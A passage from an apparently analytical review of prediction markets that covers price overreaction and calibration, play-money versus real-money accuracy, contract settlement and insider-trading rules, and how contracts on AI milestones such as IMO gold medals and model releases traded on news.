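Newer evidence also suggests that liquidity doesn't slow prices down. In Kalshi's basketball markets, vivid plays left larger gaps between price and benchmark when liquidity was low, and on Manifold, busier markets recovered faster from random pushes. Heavier trading may help prices absorb news without removing a steady bias against favourites. Traders who correct such a bias have to hold the contract until the end, usually for an average gain of a few cents, though Kalshi's political contracts priced at 75 cents gained about 14 cents.

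### Why calibration cannot reveal overreaction

Moshrefi found basketball prices on Kalshi close to calibrated in mid-game, while Angelini and De Angelis found that prices in the same league moved only 64% as far as their benchmark within a minute. Both results can be right, because prices can be calibrated without reflecting the latest news. If every price in a market is correct at noon and nobody trades for the rest of the day, 70% of the contracts priced at 70 cents will pay out. At 6 p.m. those contracts still cost 70 cents, so the prices are still perfectly calibrated, although they don't reflect the last six hours of news.

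Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose 1,000 contracts rise from 50 to 60 cents after weak news that justifies only 55, and another 1,000 rise from 50 to 60 after strong news that justifies 65. Prices overreacted in the first group and underreacted in the second. Of the 2,000 contracts at 60 cents, 550 + 650 = 1,200 pay out, or 60%, which matches the price. Augenblick and colleagues' experiments would lead us to expect this mixture.

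Prices become too extreme, and the calibration slope falls below 1, if traders overreact to most news or if they are too confident in the favourite regardless of the news. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* suggests that weather traders overreact to forecasts, and the overpriced temperature favourites on Polymarket are consistent with this. Neither study compares price changes with changes in the forecasts, so the favourites may already have been overpriced before the latest forecast. Qiu and Qiu plan to compare prices with public forecasts made at the same time.

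The existing trade records would allow a better test. A researcher could compare contracts that had just risen from 50 cents to 60 with contracts that had just fallen from 70 cents to 60. If the earlier prices were right and traders moved them 10 points when 8 would have been correct, the first group should win 58% of the time and the second 62%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,400 independent contracts in each group. Sports markets can supply that many within a few seasons, but Kalshi's political record through the end of 2025 contains only 850 events.

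## Play money compared with real money

Nearly all the prices discussed so far come from exchanges where traders bet real money. Prices would presumably respond more slowly to news if traders risked only play money, but there is little evidence either way, because most researchers have compared the two kinds of market before the news arrived.

The study closest to the question is *Event Studies in Real- and Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Slamka, Soukhoroukova and Spann, 2008). An event study takes the price change around a piece of news, subtracts the change expected without the news, and averages the result over many similar events. Economists usually use this method with shares, for example to estimate how much a product announcement adds to a company's value. The expected change for a correctly priced contract is about zero, so the method amounts to averaging the price changes. Slamka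 and colleagues tried it on two data sets and concluded that it gives robust and valid results with both real money and play money.

Play-money traders therefore notice news and move prices enough to be useful to researchers. This does not show that they react as fast as real-money traders. Suppose a report should raise a contract from 40 cents to 50. One market reaches 50 in ten seconds, and another rises only to 47 over the afternoon. With enough events, a study of daily price changes would detect a clear reaction in both.

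### Accuracy before the event

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices for 208 professional American football games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The researchers used the last trade before noon on game day, typically several hours before kickoff. On TradeSports the favourites had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of the time. On NewsFutures they had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8% of the time. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a contest against 1,947 people who stated their own probabilities. After 14 weeks NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

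A draw over 208 games is weak evidence that the two markets were equally good. Their prices for the same game differed by 3.4 points on average. Even if TradeSports' prices had been exactly right and the whole difference had been NewsFutures' error, detecting this reliably would take about 3,500 games. The study does show that any gap in accuracy was small.

Servan-Schreiber, who then ran NewsFutures, and his colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Cash gives people a stronger reason to look for information. But traders on a play-money site can't add outside money, so those with the most to bet are mostly people who have forecast well before. Football suits play money because newspapers and broadcasters have already done much of the research.

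If that explanation is right, real-money markets should do better than play-money markets where information is harder to find. Rosenbloom and Notz reported in 2006 that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sport. They used a sequential test, which adds up the evidence event by event until one side is clearly ahead.

Real money improves forecasts only if traders can win enough of it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket generally forecast better than models based on polls. Kalshi's contracts on individual House districts were an exception. They ran for only six days and attracted little trading, and the paper attributes their poor accuracy to the small rewards.

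Some play-money sites also do well outside sport. Hypermind, which mostly covers politics and economics, shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders and gives no new play money to those who run out. The operator's own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), gives Hypermind a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.119 halfway through each market's life. After an adjustment for subject matter, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151.

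The questions were different, though, and the scoring favours Hypermind because it treats each candidate in a crowded race as a separate forecast. Someone who knows nothing about a ten-candidate race and gives each candidate a 10% chance scores 0.09, while someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question and answers 50% scores a worse 0.25. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three sites are in the same range, which seems fair.

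### Manifold in two American elections

Manifold's forecasts on the day before the 2022 midterms scored better than those of Polymarket and PredictIt, according to firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, by arpitrage, also put Manifold slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight's model.

firstsigma had an unusually good view of how this happened, having placed the largest bet on Manifold that the Democrats would win the Senate. The reason for the bet was simply that FiveThirtyEight gave them a better chance than the real-money markets did. It pulled Manifold's price towards the model, which turned out to be closer to the result. Manifold also ran a separate tournament with essentially the same trading rules but different users. There the Republicans had a 74% chance of winning the Senate, compared with 58% on the main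 site. They lost, and the tournament had the worst score of all the forecasts in the comparison. The 16-point gap can't be due to play money, since both sites used it.

Two years later the order seems to have reversed. *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* reports that just before the 2024 election, Manifold and other forecasters without cash stakes gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance, while the real-money markets gave him about 60%. Trump's win only slightly favors the 60% estimate, because a win is 1.2 times as likely at a 60% chance as at 50%. The essay's author had been 90% confident that the 50% group was right, and calculated that the result should lower this to 88%.

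A Manifold user comparing the two sites across many 2024 contracts also leaned towards Polymarket, which had given Trump better odds in nearly every swing state. These state contracts are far from independent, and in both years the site that gave better odds to the party that did well got the better score. firstsigma had warned that the comparison would depend largely on chance for this reason, and estimated that it would take 10 to 50 elections like 2022 to establish a real difference.

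Two comments under the same Manifold question concern the vote count itself, which none of these scores cover. One user wrote that Manifold was "way too slow to react to information on election night", and another replied that this was typical, because Polymarket has more traders and they are faster. I find this believable, but neither user gave prices or times.

### What it costs to move the price

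On a site with an automated market maker, the formula determines how much someone must spend to move the price. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If the market maker has sold Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, it sets

price of "yes" = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. Raising the price from p to q then costs

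b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Moving a price from 30% to 60% costs b × ln(0.7/0.4), which is about 56 units of play money when b is 100 and 560 when b is 1,000.

With b at 100, the 56 units buy 125 contracts. If the news justifies 60%, those contracts are worth 75 units on average, and the buyer expects to gain 19. If the buyer was merely excited and 30% is still correct, a second trader can return the price to 30% by spending 69 units on 125 "no" contracts, with an expected gain of 18. A single careful trader can therefore correct the error, but someone has to make the trade. When Rasooly and Rozzi moved Manifold prices at random, most of the error remained a week later.

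A shortage of money can also look like underreaction. If the first person to see the news has only 20 units to spend, the price stops at 43%, even though that person believes 60% is right. A larger b reduces how far foolish trades move the price, but traders also need more money to move it in response to real news. In a thesis on these markets, Hassoun models the price's response as depending on both the market's design and traders' tolerance for risk. Someone who dislikes risk stops buying before the price reaches their own estimate.

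Manifold uses a different formula. Its market maker holds a pool of "yes" contracts and a pool of "no" contracts. In the simplest case, a question that opens at 50%, it keeps

"yes" pool × "no" pool = constant

and sets the price of "yes" at the "no" pool divided by the sum of the two pools. When someone spends 10 mana on "yes", the formula adds 10 contracts to each pool and then hands over "yes" contracts until the product is back at its old value. For questions that open at other probabilities, Manifold gives the two pools unequal weights.

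| Price move | Logarithmic rule, b = 100 | Manifold's rule, pools of 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 56 | 57 |
| 60% to 90% | 139 | 178 |
| 90% to 99% | 230 | 695 |

The two rules hardly differ at mid-range prices, but near certainty Manifold's price is much harder to move. Someone who knows that the answer is "yes" must spend 695 mana to move the price from 90% to 99%, for a profit of 23 mana. Late on election night, a Manifold price of 93% may mean that traders have doubts, or only that nobody with enough mana wants a return of a few percent.

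Manifold users can also leave standing orders at prices they choose, and the price can't move past an order until other people's trades have filled it. If somebody has offered to sell a large amount at 60% and gone offline, the price can stay at 60% after good news until buyers have taken the whole offer.

### Who is watching

Mana profits count towards a trader's reputation and ranking on Manifold, and they reward speed as cash profits do. Suppose a question with pools of that size stands at 30% when news settles it as "yes". The first trader can raise the price to 99% by spending 930 mana, for a profit of 143 mana. That profit was worth $1.43 at the exchange rate during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which is too little for a business to staff a night shift. Someone who enjoys following elections might stay up anyway, so a play-money site could update quickly on a major election night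 but hours late after an obscure announcement.

Rankings can also encourage risky bets. A trader in tenth place who wants to finish first gains little from safe bets, and losing has almost no consequences on a site that refills empty accounts. NewsFutures did this, and its prices were slightly more extreme than those on TradeSports, but the difference was too small to show that refilling accounts caused it.

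Neglected questions are easier to find on play-money sites. For an undergraduate thesis, a Manifold user paired about 100 of the site's markets with equivalent ones on Polymarket and plotted their daily prices against each other (Manifold, 2025). Several pairs appeared as horizontal lines because Polymarket's price had moved for some time while Manifold's stayed the same, including one on how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024. The comparison favors Polymarket, because its price is the midpoint of the best buy and sell offers and can move without a trade.

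Manifold lets users trade through bots, which can fill some of the gaps. A bot that copies Polymarket's prices keeps a Manifold price current while its owner sleeps, but only for questions that Polymarket also lists, and it copies Polymarket's mistakes too. A bot that bets against every sudden jump would quickly reverse the price change caused by an excited trader, but would also slow the response to real news. Nobody seems to have measured how much of either kind of trading happens on Manifold when news breaks.

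### The final hours

There is little direct evidence on play-money prices in the last hours before an outcome beyond those two users' complaints. The accuracy studies use prices from noon before a game, the day before a vote or halfway through a market's life. Manifund's project *comparing forecasting platform accuracy* tracks prices over time on Manifold, Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. At its last update it had 43 matching questions, but errors in the data were still being fixed.

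*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices were on average about 8 points too high three days after a question opened and about 1 point too high three days before it resolved. A reader pointed out that the author had selected questions by how long they lasted and how many traders they eventually had, which nobody could have known at the time. The author agreed and decided to take the post down.

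Repeating the analysis properly is difficult because Manifold replaces a question's planned closing time with the actual one when the question resolves early. A researcher who counts back from that time makes the same sorting error as in the studies of hockey games.

A simpler test would be to record the prices of matching Manifold and Polymarket contracts every minute during a vote count, and measure how long Manifold takes to make half of Polymarket's move. This would compare the sites' speed but not their accuracy. On election night in 2020, Joe Biden's chance fell to 21% on Betfair. A play-money site whose price didn't follow would have looked slow, but its price would probably have been more accurate.

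## Between the outcome and the payout

A contract can keep trading after everyone knows what happened. By then its price is an estimate of how the exchange will rule, and the ruling can differ from the event. Kalshi's contracts on state attorneys general, for example, originally paid according to the party of the person sworn in, so if the winner had died before the ceremony, the votes alone would not have determined the payout.

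The terms of those contracts also contain copying errors. They refer to the attorney general of a city, and they define the election year as the year of a lieutenant governor's race. No sensible trader expects Kalshi to apply those phrases literally, so even a careful reader of the rules has to guess which words the exchange will ignore.

### How Kalshi decides

Every Kalshi contract names a source, such as a statistics office, and the results that make "yes" win. After trading closes, Kalshi checks the source and determines the outcome. According to Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mainly on when the source's data arrive. The result then remains open to dispute until a timer ends (Kalshi's *Market Lifecycle*). Combos take longer because each one goes through its own review after its last event finishes.

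If Kalshi has doubts about an outcome, it can refer the contract to its Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, since amended in part, the committee decides within 24 hours and its decision is final. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that traders have no independent appeal and no outside ombudsman.

Election contracts used to pay out only after certification or the swearing-in, so people could trade them for months after the winner was known. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) changed this for US elections from 31 October 2025. Kalshi may now pay once at least four of eight named news organisations have declared a winner, none of the eight has contradicted them, and 48 hours have passed without a retraction.

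The change also applied to contracts that people already held. Kalshi expected it to have almost no effect on who would be paid, and expected to compensate earlier buyers in the 2025 elections if they would have been paid under the old rule but not under the new one. The risk is small, since according to the filing the Associated Press made more than 5,000 correct calls in 2024 and no consequential error. But the outcome of a contract can now depend on the judgement of decision desks instead of an official act.

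### How Polymarket decides

On Polymarket, most rulings come from UMA, a separate system in which the holders of a digital token vote on disputed answers. The current procedure, as Polymarket documents it, has up to four steps:

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves.
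3. A first dispute leads to a second proposal and another chance to dispute.
4. A second dispute leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours, followed by a vote of about 48 hours.

A fully disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Trading continues until then, so the price during those days reflects how traders expect the vote to go. Contracts on short-term cryptocurrency movements don't go through this procedure, because a program compares two average prices and pays the winners.

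Most markets accept proposals only from approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although the documentation says anyone can propose. To qualify, an address must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them accurate (UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*). In the first month after the restriction began in September 2025, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). One month is a short test, and the mix of questions may also have changed, but one would expect a fall after excluding beginners.

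Somebody still has to be watching during the two-hour window. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes this point when explaining how a baseball market on the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly. The bond also discourages small holders from disputing. Leaving aside any reward for a successful dispute, someone with $100 at stake must be 88% sure of winning to justify risking the $750 bond, while someone with $2,000 at stake needs to be only 27% sure.

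### What a price of 96 cents means

Suppose an election has a clear winner, whose contract trades at 96 cents with 20 days to go until the payout. At an interest rate of 4% a year, waiting for the dollar costs

100 cents × 0.04 × 20/365 = 0.2 cents.

The other 3.8 cents must come from fees, limits on capital or the risk of an unexpected ruling. At the 0.07 rate in Kalshi's older schedule, a taker's fee at this price is just under 0.3 cents. Kalshi charges nothing more when a simple yes-or-no contract pays out (Kalshi's *Market Settlement*), so about 3.5 cents must come from capital limits or the risk of an unexpected ruling.

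The effect of limited capital on the price is harder to estimate. A buyer at 96 cents earns 4.2% in 20 days, or 76% a year without compounding, but the traders who follow these contracts may be unable to buy more because their money is tied up elsewhere or they already hold as many contracts as the exchange allows. If the remaining buyers require 20% a year, waiting costs 1.1 cents instead of 0.2, and the part of the discount that covers the risk of a strange ruling falls to 2.6 cents.

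A contract's price alone can't separate the discount for waiting to be paid from the discount for the risk of an unexpected ruling. Comparing it with a contract that pays on the same day and whose outcome can't be disputed would help. If the first contract trades at 96 cents and the second at 98.5, the risk of an unexpected ruling is probably worth about 2.5 cents.

Whatever the cause, the price has to climb from 96 cents to a dollar if the expected ruling comes. A drift test that includes these weeks will record the climb as underreaction to the election result, although traders may have understood the result correctly. The same trades can distort calibration studies. Contracts that cost 90 or 95 cents after a clear result nearly always pay, which makes prices look too close to 50%. Some of the miscalibration that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found in Kalshi's political contracts may come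 from these trades.

### PredictIt after the 2020 election

The gap was much wider than 4 cents in November 2020. News organisations called Georgia for Joe Biden on 13 November, an audit confirmed the result on the 19th, and the state certified it on the 20th. Singh found that a contract on Biden winning Georgia still cost 88 cents on PredictIt two days after certification. The Michigan contract cost 90 cents one day before that state certified its result and 18 days after news organisations had called it. Donald Trump was contesting both results, and PredictIt did not settle its contract on the presidency until the Electoral College met in December.

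Fees explain part of the discount. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, so someone who deposited money, bought at 88 cents, won and withdrew everything kept about 94 cents per contract. With these fees, nobody would deposit new money to buy at more than 94.5 cents, even if the outcome were certain. The price was still 6.5 cents below that limit in Georgia and 4.5 cents below it in Michigan, and three weeks' interest explains almost none of this gap.

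Because of the $850 limit, a new depositor could earn at most about $57 from the Georgia contract. Correcting the price therefore required many people to go to some trouble for a small reward.

Limits and fees explain why a wrong price survives, but somebody must first be willing to trade at it. One possibility is that buyers of the other side really saw a 12% chance that Trump would overturn Georgia. Singh doubts this because of PredictIt's contracts on the margin in the Electoral College, where Biden led by 74 votes:

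| Contract on 22 November | Price in cents |
|---|---|
| Trump wins by 10–29 votes | 3 |
| Trump wins by 30–59 | 4 |
| Trump wins by 60–99 | 5 |
| Trump wins by 280 or more | 8 |

Prices implied that a Trump landslide was more likely than a narrow Trump win, although his lawsuits, if they had a chance, should have been more likely to overturn just enough states for him to win. Singh points out that One American News, a network Trump had recommended to supporters, suggested he might have won by 410 electoral votes to 128, a margin of 282. On this account, some traders believed it.

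The evidence is circumstantial, because Singh had no information about who bought the contracts or why. The landslide contract also covers a wider range of results than the others. Fees alone could have kept the 3-to-5-cent contracts at those prices. A new depositor who bet against the 5-cent contract would have lost half a cent after fees even if the bet won. Only the 8-cent price left a profit, of about 2 cents, and it best fits Singh's explanation.

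### When the wording decides

People disagreed about facts in these 2020 contracts, but a well-known 2025 dispute on Polymarket was about the meaning of a word. The market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers and a collared shirt. Several news organisations called it a suit, and others disagreed. People traded more than $200 million on the question, and it resolved to "no" in July after a series of disputes.

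Everyone had seen the photographs, so the remaining uncertainty was about the ruling. Someone could be 90% sure that Zelensky had worn a suit and still think "yes" was worth only 20 cents, if they expected UMA's voters to disagree. A fall from 80 cents to 20 during such a dispute may be a correct response to signs of how the vote will go, but it would look like a wild overreaction to a reader who reads the price as the probability that the event happened.

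Polymarket can add a clarification after trading has begun, but the clarification may not change the fundamental intent of the question. The whitelist does little to help with disputes over wording, since a proposer with an excellent record on football scores has no special insight into what counts as a suit. Large token holders have an advantage in these disputes because they know how they will vote and can trade while the market is still open.

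### Missing figures and last-price payouts

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published September's jobs report on 20 November, 48 days late. It never published an unemployment rate for October, because nobody had collected the data.

A late figure is a simpler problem than one that never appears, because Kalshi's rules let it postpone a contract's expiry. At 4% interest, waiting 48 more days costs about half a cent per dollar. If the source announces that it will never publish the figure, some contract terms let Kalshi bring the expiry forward instead, and it then has to pay holders without a result. Under the rulebook of January 2025, it may pay "yes" holders the last traded price and "no" holders the rest of the dollar. If it considers the last price unfair, its review committee divides the money.

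This rule affects what the price means while publication is still in doubt. Let k be the chance that the figure appears, and q the chance that it exceeds the threshold if it does. If the contract pays its own last price when the figure is missing, its value is roughly

p = k × q + (1 − k) × p,

and the solution is p = q. The price estimates the probability that unemployment exceeds the threshold, given that the figure is published. The shutdown by itself gives no reason for it to move.

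A contract that resolves to "no" when the figure is missing is worth only k × q. With q at 60% and a 30% chance that the figure never appears, that is 42 cents instead of 60. Its price can fall by 18 cents without any news about unemployment. Someone comparing two venues with different rules could easily mistake the price gap for a disagreement about the economy.

Once everyone knows the figure will never appear, k is zero and the equation for the last-price rule becomes p = p, which any price satisfies. If the last trade was at 40 cents, a trader who owns 10,000 contracts could then gain $1,000 by buying a few more at 50 cents. The only safeguard is Kalshi's power to reject an unfair price.

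Kalshi also settles contracts at the last price when the person concerned dies. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes an Iran-related contract that had about $21.7 million in trading when Kalshi halted it on 28 February 2026. Citing an exception in the contract's rules, the exchange paid holders the last price before the death. On 2 March it filed an amendment to add the exception to its rulebook. A trader who had bought at a higher price on early reports of the death would have lost money, even though the reports were true.

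Under such a rule, the price can be far below the probability that most readers have in mind. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of resigning this year, a 15% chance of dying in office and a 75% chance of staying. The leader has a 25% chance of leaving office, but a contract on the leader's departure is worth only about 12 cents, because its price reflects the chance of resignation given that the leader survives (10 out of 85).

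### Trading by people who already know

Some people know the outcome before the public does. Suppose public evidence suggests a 30% chance that two companies will announce a merger on Friday, and the contract trades at 30 cents. On Thursday, an employee who has seen the signed agreement buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. On Friday, the companies announce the merger.

| Day | Change in the benchmark | Change in the price |
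|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0 | +30 |
| Friday | +70 | +40 |

Thursday's price move looks like an overreaction because the public evidence had not changed, while Friday's looks like an underreaction, with a slope of 0.57. But the insider's trades improved the forecast: the squared error on Thursday evening was 0.16, when it would have been 0.49 at 30 cents.

After a price jumps because of insider trading, it tends to rise further, whereas a jump caused by overreaction tends to reverse. Researchers can detect this difference in a large sample, but someone watching a single contract can't tell which kind of jump they are seeing.

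The other traders face the same problem. Suppose one in five sudden large purchases comes from someone who knows the answer, and the rest are equally likely to be right or wrong. A large "yes" purchase is then 1.5 times as likely if the merger is coming as if it isn't, so the correct price rises from 30 cents to 39. Most of these purchases come from people who know nothing, so the price will often fall back to 30. The rise to 39 was still correct in those cases, because on the other occasions the price goes on to a dollar.

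Traders who suspect insiders everywhere will overreact and push the price well above 39. Anyone willing to lose some money on a large, uninformed bet can exploit that suspicion to mislead people who use the price as a forecast.

Insider trading can also make later forecasts worse. All of the employee's profit comes from the traders on the other side. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that uninformed traders may withdraw if they believe they keep losing to insiders, which would reduce liquidity.

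An insider who can sell before the payout may also profit from spreading false information. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) describes how George Santos, a former congressman, traded in February 2026 on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the prices of contracts he intended to buy, and Kalshi found that the prices did move. Traders had some reason to believe him, since he should have known his own plans better than anyone else.

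### The rules in late 2026

Santos made $17,839.57. In August, Kalshi suspended him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit. A penalty of that size deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of getting caught is above one in four.

Kalshi bars members from trading on a contract if they have material non-public information about the event, work for the source that will settle it, or can influence the outcome. The January 2025 rulebook extended the third ban to members with any influence, however small, which, read literally, would stop voters from betting on their own elections.

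Contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges fall under the federal Commodity Exchange Act (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). The CFTC's anti-fraud rule generally forbids trading on secret information only when a person obtained it by deception or uses it in breach of a duty. The rule does not require everyone to know the same things, so a farming company may trade on what it knows about its own harvest, and an analyst may trade on a private model of the vote count.

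The CFTC's enforcement division asserted its authority over insider trading in event contracts on 25 February 2026, after two disciplinary cases at Kalshi (Willkie, 2026, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory*). Other cases have followed, including that of a KPMG employee who reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the accounting firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, is also watching for insider trading, and contracts on company earnings have raised questions about which agency is responsible (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*).

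Exchanges need to know who their traders are to enforce rules against insider trading. Kalshi announced in June that people would have to verify their employer before trading in certain markets (Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets*). That would help catch an auditor, or an AI company's engineer who knows a release date, but not a friend they tell. Polymarket has published insider trading rules for its American exchange and its international platform, where people trade through cryptocurrency wallets and are harder to identify.

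A final CFTC rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and, from 29 January 2027, moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 30 November 2026). Until then, and probably afterwards on platforms outside the CFTC's reach, a sudden price move before any public news may come from an insider, a manipulator or an excited amateur, and the price chart looks the same in each case.

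## Markets on AI capabilities and AI incidents when news breaks

Contracts on AI usually concern a milestone, a place in a public ranking or a model's release date. The news that moves their prices comes mostly from the companies that build the models, so some of those companies' staff know it first. Researchers have followed basketball prices minute by minute, but nobody seems to have done this for AI contracts. Most of what we know about how they traded comes from scattered price readings.

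### Olympiad gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35, and Google announced the same score for its own model on Monday. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

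Traders had thought this less likely than not. On Manifold, the price of *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* was 69% when people had traded 110,000 mana on it, 52% at 150,000 mana, and 44% at 250,000. These readings are undated, but their order is clear because total volume only grows. People discussing the result online that weekend recalled a price of about 50% a week before the announcement and 26% just before it.

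That week, outside testers ran publicly available models on the new problems, and the best of them earned about 31% of the points. The companies said nothing. A fall from 50% to 26% is correct only if both events together were almost three times as likely if no gold medal was coming as if one was.

That seems too much. The contract covered any AI, including models that companies had not released. The public models' poor scores were also not very surprising. Before the contest, the research group Epoch AI had pointed out that the best general-purpose models could solve two of six problems in a similar American competition, while Google's specialised AlphaProof had solved four of six at the 2024 IMO. The lack of company announcements was weak evidence too, because companies working with the organisers had agreed to delay them, though few traders could have known this. Traders did have one good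 reason for doubt, since a company had to choose to attempt the problems and report its score within a month of the contest.

The difficulty of the problems was also evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. Anyone who could judge this once the problems were public had a reason to raise their estimate, but the price fell during those days. Epoch AI made its judgement in August, when it was easier to make. The fall was probably an overreaction to weak evidence, but the gold medals alone do not prove that, since an event with a 26% chance happens about one time in four.

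The price of Polymarket's contract on the same achievement fell almost to zero and stayed there. According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, 929 traders traded about $1 million on "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?", and the last buyers of "yes" paid 0.1 cents. The contract paid only if one of two prize competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad, showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required the model's code to be public before the contest began, which ruled out a company's secret experiment. That price was therefore a reasonable forecast of the payout, but useless for estimating whether AI had reached gold-medal level.

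A third contract, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, paid if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researchers who had disagreed about the question in 2022, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In 2024, the contract jumped by 20 points around the news of AlphaProof's silver-medal score and by 30 points around the release of OpenAI's o1 model. Traders then argued over whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Manifold resolved the contract on 9 December, almost five months after the companies' announcements.

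The narrowest version, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, stood at 12% in one reading, after nine people had traded 391 mana. Researchers got a public model to solve five problems by adding software that prompted it and checked its work. One trader then found in a footnote that they had given it small hints on two of them, and others debated whether the added software would have disqualified the model anyway.

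### The best model in August 2025

Polymarket also ran a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-5. It was settled using LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score in the text table at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with "style control" off. Style control adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes for an answer that is no better. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win.

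GPT-5 took first place on LMArena across all categories, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This did not decide the contract, because a model can lead with the adjustment on and trail with it off, and rivals still had about three weeks to respond. Suppose OpenAI's contract costs 70 cents before the launch, and the unadjusted table then shows GPT-5 a few points behind Google's model. A fall to 20 cents might be about right, since OpenAI would have to overtake Google by the end of the month, though some could take it as a sign that GPT-5 had failed.

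No study has traced this contract's price through launch day, so it is unclear whether traders misread the rules, the early scores or neither. The rules alone could justify a large swing. Prices on such contracts also don't measure the size of a company's lead, because a contract on the first-place company pays the full dollar however small that lead is. It could trade at 99 cents with a lead of one point. CSET called GPT-5 a small step, a few percentage points ahead of its rivals on most tests.

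Traders bet on the same question in later months. Struct shows Anthropic with an 85% chance of having the best model at the end of June 2026, on $1.79 million of trading. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models that June, which could have been a good test of how traders handle a surprise, but nobody seems to have published prices from before and after the withdrawal.

### A leaked release and a perfect score in 2026

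The clearest record of a price responding to AI news concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026. Signs of the model had leaked through Codex, the company's programming tool. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, gives Polymarket's prices for two deadlines:

| Release by | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 64% | 93% |
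| 30 April | 89% | 98.9% |

Traders already expected the model within weeks, so what they learned from the leak was mainly the timing. The difference between the two prices, which gives the chance of a release between 24 and 30 April, fell from 25% to about 6%.

By Bayes' rule, a rise from 64% to 93% requires evidence 7.5 times as likely if the release was due by the 23rd as if it was not. The leak may have had to be stronger evidence than that, because the 64% price was a week old. If a release had been equally likely on each of the seven days, six days without one would have lowered the price to about 20%. Traders probably had a particular day in mind, so the actual fall would have been smaller. A leak from the company's own software is strong evidence, and OpenAI released the model that same day. The rise looks like a correct response, though one success is not enough to tell whether 93%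 was a better estimate than 85%. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that trading reached $342,392 in 24 hours.

In July 2026 an AI achieved a perfect score at that year's IMO, according to LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). Polymarket had a contract on a gold medal in 2026, but Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* shows that it relied on the same two prize competitions as the 2025 contract, so a perfect score by itself was no reason for the price to rise to a dollar. One reading on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) gives a price of 22%, on only about $10,000 of trading since the previous November, but it is undated and so cannot show how traders responded in July.

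### Trading by AI company staff

Polymarket traders had also anticipated GPT-5. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% chance of release by 10 August 2025 and speculation that insiders had made large purchases from new accounts. OpenAI's chief executive had hinted at the release and the press had published leaks, so outsiders also had reasons to buy.

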